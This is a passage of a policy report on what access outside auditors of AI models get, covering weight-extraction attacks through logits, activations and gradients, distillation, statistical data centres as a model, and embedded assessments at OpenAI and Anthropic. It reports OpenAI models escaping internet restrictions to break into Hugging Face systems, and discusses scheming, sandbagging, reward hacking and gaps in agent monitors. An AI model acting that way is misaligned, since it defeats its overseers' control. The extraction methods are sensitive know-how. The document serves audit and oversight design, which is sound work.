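Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For five of the models, their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated a width of 757 when the actual width is 768, and they concluded that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

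On commercial models they had to get around the interface, which showed only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens, to make the model use them more or less often. By adding a large bias B to token i, they could push it into the top five next to the usual favourite, R. The two log-probabilities y then give the difference between the original scores:

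z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query covers four new tokens, so one full list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. The queries were still cheap. OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
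| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the last two models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, which cost under $1,000 to produce, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores, and the rank levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted lists would have inflated the result. Known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token.

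OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding queries that both use a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that such limits would be enough, since an attacker can still adjust the bias until a different token ranks first and infer the scores from that. They estimated that this slower method would cost about $16,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with about $500 with log-probabilities. Removing the logit bias would work, but customers use it for harmless purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

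Neither team thought the stolen layer was very useful on its own. If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096 and 7 billion weights, its last layer holds about 410 million of them, or 6 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to use it to recover the next layer. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to think of the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed the model without telling them.

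An auditor could do all this far more easily than a customer if the developer is careless about which scores it shares. A model computes a full list of scores at every position in a text. If the model's width is 8,192 and the auditor receives every full list, the auditor can find the width and the last layer up to G from one document of a little over 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. Sharing log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, without a logit bias, is much safer. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full lists from such an interface. Anyone requesting "log-probabilities", which Charnock and colleagues place in AL2, should therefore specify how many per position.

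### What activations and gradients reveal

An observer who can see a layer's inputs as well as its outputs no longer faces the ambiguity over G. Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply the incoming vector by a table W. With one token's input vector in each row of X, and the matching outputs in the rows of Y,

X W = Y

In a layer two numbers wide, if one token enters as (1, 0) and leaves as (3, 5), the first row of W must be (3, 5). If a second token enters as (1, 1) and leaves as (4, 7), subtracting the first row from (4, 7) gives the second row, (1, 2), so two tokens are enough to recover all four weights. The inputs have to be independent, because an observer would have learned nothing new if the second token had entered as (2, 0).

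Now take a width of 8,192, the width of Llama 3.3 70B, and a layer with as many outputs as inputs. W contains 8,192 × 8,192 weights, about 67 million. Each output number is a weighted sum of the 8,192 inputs, so each token supplies one equation for each column of W, and each column has 8,192 unknowns. With 8,192 independent tokens, X is a square table with an inverse, and the observer can compute

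W = X⁻¹ Y

At two bytes per number, X and Y take up about 134 megabytes each. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the observer needs one more token. A developer could not make the release safe by providing a few tokens fewer than the observer needs, because the observer could still work out the layer's output for every input that is a combination of those already seen.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of attack on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They studied a cryptographic scheme in which the customer's computer does some of the model's arithmetic and therefore sees the activations entering and leaving every linear layer. The scheme shuffles the numbers in each activation vector before the customer's computer sees them. Even 100 numbers can be arranged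 in more than 10^157 ways, so the scheme's designers thought the activations would be useless to a thief.

But shuffling changes only the order of the numbers, not their values. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly. Tiny rounding errors made each set of activations slightly different, and they could put the vectors into a common order by matching the numbers closest in value. They never learned the original order, but they didn't need it, because a network with consistently reordered weights computes the same thing. At normal commercial prices, the queries for either model would have cost less than a dollar.

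The copies were imperfect at first. Repeating one prompt produces nearly identical vectors, which makes the equations sensitive to small errors, so the team used 16 times as many queries as the theory requires. Even then, the copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 47.9 on a standard text, against 21.1 for the original. At most six minutes of further training reduced it to 21.2. Accuracy fell as models grew, and the attacker had to know the architecture in advance. Both models are also tiny by current standards. For frontier models, the experiment helps identify what an interface should never release, but it gives little evidence of how accurate a copy would be.

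Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. In the toy model, the score for "Austin" is 2 times the first activation plus 1 times the second. The gradient of that score with respect to the activations is (2, 1), which is the row of W for "Austin". At a width of 8,192, one gradient reveals 8,192 weights. Carlini and colleagues note that Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone with access to gradients could copy a small two-layer network almost perfectly.

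Access to activations does not necessarily let an auditor rebuild the model. Solving the equation for W requires both the inputs and outputs of the same linear layer, whereas a probe needs only one vector per token, from one place. Activations from the ends of two consecutive network layers can't serve as X and Y, because there are an attention step and nonlinear functions between them, so no single W connects the two. An attacker could train a substitute to imitate that part of the model, but this would take much more data and give only an approximation. Even recovering one square table of 67 million weights would expose only about 0.1% of a 70-billion-weight model.

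Kinds of access that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An auditor building a lie detector might naturally request both the activations entering the last layer and the full output scores. These are the layer's inputs and outputs, so with 8,192 tokens whose activations are linearly independent, the auditor could compute the layer's weights without the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues faced.

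### Copying what a model can do

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) classes this as extraction of functionality, and treats the extraction of training data and of prompts as separate categories. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but forbid competitors to distil them.

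In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, which it said had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of generating even more exchanges. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a later figure of 151 million between May and July.

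The US government takes the same view. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models in Goodfire's tests, partly on data from Claude Fable 5. These are accusations by a competitor and a rival government, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models learned from them. Still, the accusations suggest that buying ordinary access in bulk is already a practical way to take something of value.

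*The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that richer outputs from a model give an imitator more to train on. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that distillation is substantially more effective with a model's written reasoning than with its answers alone. Developers therefore tend to hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether showing only summaries of a model's reasoning is enough to protect against distillation. The researchers gave the summaries and answers to a weak model, asked it to fill in the missing steps, and trained a student on the result. Then they trained the student further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The student improved about as much as one trained on full reasoning. The attack also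 worked with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. However, the team had the resources to run reinforcement learning only on students of up to 3 billion weights, so it is unclear how much a competitor training a frontier model would gain.

### What an audit adds

The added risk rises unevenly from black-box to white-box access. For dangerous knowledge, most of the increase comes at AL1, where the auditor can get answers that the developer refuses to give customers. An audit adds less risk for memorised data, because outsiders can already extract some of it. It also adds less for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. AL1 auditors receive the prompt, but users can often coax it out of a model in conversation, according to the survey of threats to AI agents.

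Developers can also make it hard for an auditor to distill a model by limiting the number of queries. Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 transcripts per model for their lie detectors, about a fifty-thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. But AL1 includes the model's written reasoning, and each full trace is probably more useful to a competitor than a summary. A developer worried about imitation therefore has more reason to restrict bulk downloads of reasoning than to refuse a probe.

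Access to internals most clearly increases the risk of leaking the weights, since customers see no hidden activations or gradients. The size of that risk depends on what leaves the developer's systems. Goyal and colleagues used 256 numbers per layer for each reply, far too few to solve for the weights of a layer 8,192 wide. Probe scores reveal even less, although an auditor who could run 8,192 different probes on the same token could work out its whole activation vector from the scores. Rules on what may leave therefore have to cover the number of results as well as their type.

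Defences against distillation can also interfere with audits. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, a description that also fits safety tests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. An auditor who tests a model through ordinary customer accounts could be mistaken for a distiller, and might then publish findings based on answers that the developer had deliberately made worse.

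## How do research data centres let outsiders study confidential records?

Statistical agencies had to solve a similar problem long before AI developers did. They hold detailed records about people and businesses and have promised to keep them confidential, but outside researchers can use those records to answer questions they couldn't answer from published tables. Many agencies therefore run research data centres, which are controlled facilities or computer systems where approved researchers analyse the records without taking them away.

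The main American example is the network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a partnership between federal statistical agencies and research institutions such as universities. The network had 37 centres in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page, although another, undated Bureau page gives 40. In October 2015 it had 20 centres, with about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects (Census Bureau, 2015).

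### One researcher's project

An economist who wants to study how young companies grow might seek access to the Longitudinal Business Database, a confidential file on American businesses. Under the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she first asks a centre's administrator whether her project fits the bureau's mandate, is feasible and is likely to benefit the bureau's programmes. The last condition exists because the law lets the bureau bring in outsiders only to help with its work.

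She then applies through a portal shared by 16 federal statistical agencies and managed by one of them, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Her database needs approval from both the Census Bureau and the tax authority. According to NCSES's *How long does it take to review an application?*, they have 24 weeks to decide, compared with 12 for a single agency. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives average review times of 53 days for single-agency applications and 129 days for multi-agency ones. These averages cover applications to all 16 agencies, not only those for work at the centres.

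The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes the next step, vetting, and the rest of her project. She must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. After a background investigation, she swears to protect the data for life and receives Special Sworn Status, which exposes her to the same penalties as a bureau employee: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Even revealing that a particular company is in the data counts as a disclosure.

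The researcher works in a locked room and may not let anyone else in, even a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Her computer is a thin client, a terminal that has no hard drive and connects to the bureau's servers, so the confidential files are never stored in the room. The terminal has no internet or email, and the bureau bans laptops and USB sticks. She can keep her phone but can't use it to call, text or browse. If she needs her own data or code, staff upload it for her. Some projects qualify for remote access.

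The researcher can't take anything out herself, including handwritten notes. Officials review each result and email her the ones they approve, which usually takes at least six weeks. When the project ends, she hands back her badge and reports on how the project benefited the bureau. The bureau holds back her final results until it has that report.

The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly, according to its *FSRDC Network Fees* page. The host institutions reimburse it for the centre's administrator and the review of results, and may pass the cost on to researchers. Other agencies charge for their own data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis set its fee for fiscal year 2026 at $7,644 for the first year of a project and $1,992 for each later year. *Fees and Invoicing*, from the National Center for Health Statistics, says that the agency's user fees often don't cover the full cost of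 the service.

It is hard to judge how well these measures prevent leaks, because the Census Bureau's handbook lists the penalties for breaches but not the number of breaches. A researcher who releases harmless results without approval faces suspension the first time, a one-year ban on new projects the second time and a lifetime ban the third. If a disclosure breaks the confidentiality laws, the bureau immediately suspends the researcher's sworn status and may refer the case for prosecution. Two breaches in a year can also lead to a centre's closure.

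Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, knew of no national statistical institute that had brought a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and most of the others come from researchers ignoring inconvenient rules. This is reassuring about motives, but a researcher could memorise a company's sales figures and mention them to a friend without anyone noticing the breach.

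### The British version

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a comparable service, the Secure Research Service. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to a virtual data centre that staff proposed to the ONS board in 2003. At the time, access to business data depended on a 1947 law written only for summary tables, and each arrangement took long legal negotiations. The Digital Economy Act 2017 replaced this with separate accreditation of projects, people, settings and outputs, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority.

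The American researcher's status is tied to one project that has to help the Census Bureau. British accreditation is more portable. *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, by Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook, describes a training course that the ONS commissioned in 2017. The course is compulsory for researchers who use the secure systems of the ONS, the UK Data Archive, the tax authority and several other bodies.

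### The Five Safes

The 2003 proposal came with a way of dividing up the problem that is now known as the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie show how three ways of releasing the same dataset rely on different controls:

| Heading | Question | Open data | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | No control | Online application | Application reviewed by a person |
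| People | Will the users handle the data properly? | No control | Licence terms | Compulsory training |
| Settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated system |
| Data | How much could the data themselves disclose? | Full anonymisation | Less detail, for example on location | Direct identifiers removed |
| Outputs | Could the published results disclose anything? | No control | No control | Manual review of every result |

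In this framework, safety is a matter of degree. Desai and colleagues describe a method in which the data owner asks each question separately, assuming the other controls can be put in place, and then judges the arrangement as a whole. A secure facility can offer very detailed records because its other controls are strict. One advocate compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which raising one slider can compensate for another.

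In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) think the framework's other controls may fail if the researchers turn out to be untrustworthy. Applicants describe their own projects, so a dishonest one can describe a harmless project and do something else. A remote user can photograph the screen, and even in a locked room a visitor can memorise what they see. Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework has no objective standard for "safe" and doesn't favour strong technical protections, such as cryptography, over weak ones.

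Green and Ritchie call part of this criticism a straw man because the framework never treated safety as absolute. They agree that the risks depend on each other, because a user's likelihood of making a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system works depends on the user's training. They also accept that there is no objective scale, but see that as a strength, because any calculated risk would rest on guesses about who might attack and what they already know. Their reply works for an agency deciding how to share its own data, but it would give little help to a developer and an auditor who disagree about whether an arrangement is safe enough.

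### Four headings applied to a closed model

Suppose an outside team wants to probe an unreleased model for sandbagging. Under "projects", the team would submit a plan naming the model version and the operations it needs, such as reading activations from one layer on up to 3,000 transcripts. The plan should leave out the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

The plan should also allow for the unexpected. The Census Bureau won't release results that fall outside a project's approved scope, and it allows at most two expansions of that scope. Such limits would work badly for an audit. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team recognised Cedar as a sandbagger only once the rules let it train the models. A team approved only to read activations would have had to stop and apply again.

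For "people", the developer would want named auditors who have passed a background check, have no ties to rival developers and have trained on the system in advance. Desai and colleagues warn against assuming that senior researchers are trustworthy. They also find that researchers take the loss of access or funding more seriously than the threat of prosecution. A developer could copy that penalty, but an auditor who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to be lenient, so someone other than the developer should decide on bans. Desai and colleagues also apply the "people" heading to data owners, who in an audit would include the engineers who load the model and could read the auditor's tests.

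The "settings" could look much like the economist's, with an isolated terminal connected to the developer's servers, tools for reading activations, and enough computing power to run the model. Census staff upload every outside file themselves, but that would have to change here because the developer's staff could see the tests. The auditor's account should also have no way to read the weights directly, whether or not the room bans cameras, because someone who could display the weights on the screen could photograph them with a phone. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, so it can show about 260 kilobytes at a time as black and white dots, at one bit per pixel. Copying the whole model would take about 540,000 screens, or just over six days at one per second.

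Under "data", a statistical agency can remove names and keep most of the useful detail. A model has nothing equivalent to remove, and if the developer altered it, the auditor would be auditing a different model. The developer can instead limit which internals the auditor sees, for example by sharing only the compressed activations that Goyal and colleagues used for their lie detectors.

The auditor could also debug the code on an open-weight model first, which would reduce the time needed on the target model. The Census Bureau has done something similar with an income survey. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes how researchers wrote their analyses using artificial records, and the bureau then ran the code on the real ones. The auditor would still have to fit the final probe on the target model, because a probe fitted to another model's activations would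 be useless there.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Outside researchers help the Census Bureau produce information, which is its purpose, whereas a developer may get nothing from an audit except a delayed product. Even the bureau reserves the right to refuse any researcher, and Desai and colleagues list projects that might criticise the data owner among the harder cases to decide. If public agencies find such projects difficult, a company should not get to decide which audits of itself are worthwhile.

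According to its handbook, the Census Bureau can also give sworn status to people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the bureau itself. They are a closer precedent for external model auditors than the economist is, because they are there to meet a legal requirement and don't need to show that their work will help the bureau.

The economist may use the records only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups. US law forbids using them to make decisions about a particular person or business. An audit is meant to judge one model and the company that made it, so a similar rule would defeat its purpose. Confidentiality terms for auditors can cover how the model works, but must leave them free to report what is wrong with it.

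A database and a model also leak differently. An average over 1,000 companies conceals each company's figure, and including more companies usually conceals it better. Results from a model all concern the same secret, so more results reveal more, as with the 8,192 probe scores that together reveal a full activation vector. But one leaked record can harm the person it describes, while a handful of leaked weights is almost useless. A locked room therefore suits weights, which nobody can memorise, better than training methods, which an expert might remember after reading a page.

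The Census Bureau keeps a running total of what each project releases from the same sample, so a researcher can't avoid extra review by splitting a large request into small ones. A developer could keep a similar total for each model. It should cover all auditors, since they could pool their results.

The economist's timetable would be too slow for an audit before release. An average multi-agency review and one six-week check of results take 171 days in total, not counting the background investigation or the research itself. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But much of the delay comes from steps that don't depend on the particular model, so developers could approve people, terminals and types of operation months ahead. The British training course suggests that several hosts can share one scheme, so that each developer wouldn't have to vet the same auditors again. Deadlines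 would help with the remaining decisions. American law requires the statistical agencies to decide on applications within set times, publish figures on their performance and hear appeals.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee access, though. Four of the 16 agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets in 2025, according to NCSES. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six datasets because it was short of resources, and cancelled most projects already using the others. NSF's *Applicant User Guide* (2026) shows that the education statistics agency was still refusing new applications in June 2026, and the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) describes substantial staff losses across the agencies since early 2025.

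A developer's engineers will probably be busiest just before a release, when an auditor most needs their help. The White House budget office had the agencies announce their pauses publicly, notify affected researchers and send it regular updates. An access agreement could require the same of a developer that suspends an audit, so that the public would not assume the unfinished audit had found no problems.

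## What access do auditors working inside AI companies get?

In an embedded assessment, auditors work within an AI company's offices and systems, where they may examine unreleased models, training records and the controls on the company's own AI agents. They study their host, whereas outside researchers at a statistical data centre study records about other people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard at access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. The paper comes from GovAI, a research organisation, and has the same first author as the January 2026 paper that defined levels AL1 to AL3.

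Apollo Research is a lab that studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. Its 2026 paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argues that outsiders have usually arrived too late, testing the final version of a model shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, which nobody can learn by prompting the model.

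### Two short visits

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed one employee at Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

The second followed an accident during internal testing, in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of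 the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't rerun the episode with one detail changed to see whether the model would do it again. In that respect they had less than black-box access. Working on site does not guarantee access to the model. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits as narrow and short.

### The September pledges

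In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Charnock and colleagues, only Amodei committed his company to an ongoing arrangement.

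"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because a salesperson and a senior researcher at the same company can have very different access. Charnock and colleagues make it more precise by comparing the auditor's access with that of staff who assess similar risks or of senior alignment researchers. They would also have the developer provide any other information the auditor requests, unless it gives the auditor a specific reason for refusing.

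Companies and auditors then began to set out what they wanted. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. It warned that assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

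Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then listed four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, find no tendency towards subversion.
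3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

This approach makes it easier to say what an audit achieved. An auditor asked to "look at safety" can report having done so however little they examined. Checking the third claim requires records of internal use, so it is clear whether the auditor had what they needed. Access to a model's internals helps mainly with the second and fourth claims, while checking the first requires training records and checking the third requires logs.

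### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire (the interpretability company whose probes detected reward hacking) and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the first three at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

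| Assessor | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them, and alignment | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
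| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; separately, OpenAI's monitors | Samples from that run's checkpoints, plus transcripts from its training and tests and its monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; their raw written reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

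A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An auditor can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, which nobody can learn from the finished model alone.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that sells interpretability tools still has a commercial reason to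 keep a large developer happy.

Goodfire has the deepest access to OpenAI's models, although its arrangement is the least like an audit. The arrangement still shows that a developer can let an outside team use its own software on the internals of closed models, which some developers might have called too risky. But the public will learn only what Goodfire publishes. A later audit could also be harder if OpenAI's researchers train their models against the warning signals that Goodfire finds.

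The other three will rely mainly on outputs and records. Transluce will read raw written reasoning, which belongs to AL1, the lowest of the three access levels in the January paper. Sampling from checkpoints is also black-box access, though to unusual models. Apollo will get tools and computing power to run its own tests, but the list of what OpenAI will provide doesn't mention activations or gradients. Still, these arrangements give auditors much more information than an ordinary outside test. For some questions, training records are more useful than any probe. For example, an auditor can check whether training rewarded deception by looking for deceptive answers that earned a high score.

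Apollo Research is sending six people for a four-month pilot, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, roughly 35 times what METR spent at Anthropic in March. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two sides intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access. OpenAI describes both METR assessments as intentions. In the first, METR would set its own priorities, but only within one training run and on agreed terms. The second, an assessment of the monitors, follows a proposal METR published in October, and the agreement on it is preliminary.

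Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies the devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve each team member, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Limits on the grounds for rejection matter because a company could otherwise keep out its harshest critics.

### Talking to staff

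Some of the strictest rules limit auditors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

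OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. This helps an auditor who already knows whom to ask, but it does little for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, because the company would hear about the conversation before it took place.

The limits are easier to defend if a company is worried about trade secrets. Employees use Slack to discuss unreleased products, personnel matters and legal advice as well as safety, so a search for one subject would turn up the others. OpenAI could reduce this bundling problem by opening only the channels where staff discuss the model being assessed, or by letting an assessor submit search terms.

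Transluce says its access is not employee-like. Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. An OpenAI spokesperson added that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

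Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since OpenAI wasn't forced to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Two of the four assessors have said publicly that their access is limited, and they are in the best position to judge it. On that evidence, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

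### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than a month after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what they had arranged. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI thought the assessment covered only "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

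*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, writing that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

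The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since Chen spoke of "initial" access and Meinke may have been describing the same first step. But OpenAI had already announced what the first stage would include, listing models and checkpoints in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke is right about the current offer, it is narrower than what OpenAI announced. Chen's remark also shows that the two sides were still negotiating the scope after OpenAI publicly announced the assessment.

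A narrow scope would do most damage to the third claim, that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose a company's records contain 20 such attempts among a million sessions, and that an auditor would recognise any attempt on reading it. If the auditor reads a random 1 percent of the sessions, the chance of finding at least one attempt is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With a random 10 percent of sessions, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Neither figure applies if the developer chooses which sessions the auditor may read, because all the attempts could be in the sessions it withholds. Records from one part of one model's training would not cover internal use. They might let Apollo check some of the first claim for that model, but would be of little help in checking the other three.

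### What the auditors may publish

Auditors also need to be free to report what they find. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of that report, says Anthropic acknowledges that it approves reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defends redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

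Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo has some control over what it publishes. It plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

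Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so this wording could cover a great deal. For example, if Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed deception because its scenarios were too obvious, the scenarios would be the evidence. OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove them, and without them readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. Transluce may tell readers if such restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

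Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Embedded assessments have the most to offer for these models, because the public has no other way to learn about them. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the findings, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did.

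Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a month, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. The rule is reasonable because a casual remark can be wrong, but it gives the company under assessment a say in which facts count as established. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

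These rights to describe the limits of the work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", are the best part of the agreements. Transluce will likewise publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But the rights can't replace missing evidence, and a company might still refuse access if it thought granting it would be worse than the embarrassment of refusing.

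Published findings can prompt people in the field to call for regulation. NPR gives the example of METR's November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its own models. The report raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. OpenAI's first phase follows some of their recommendations but not others.

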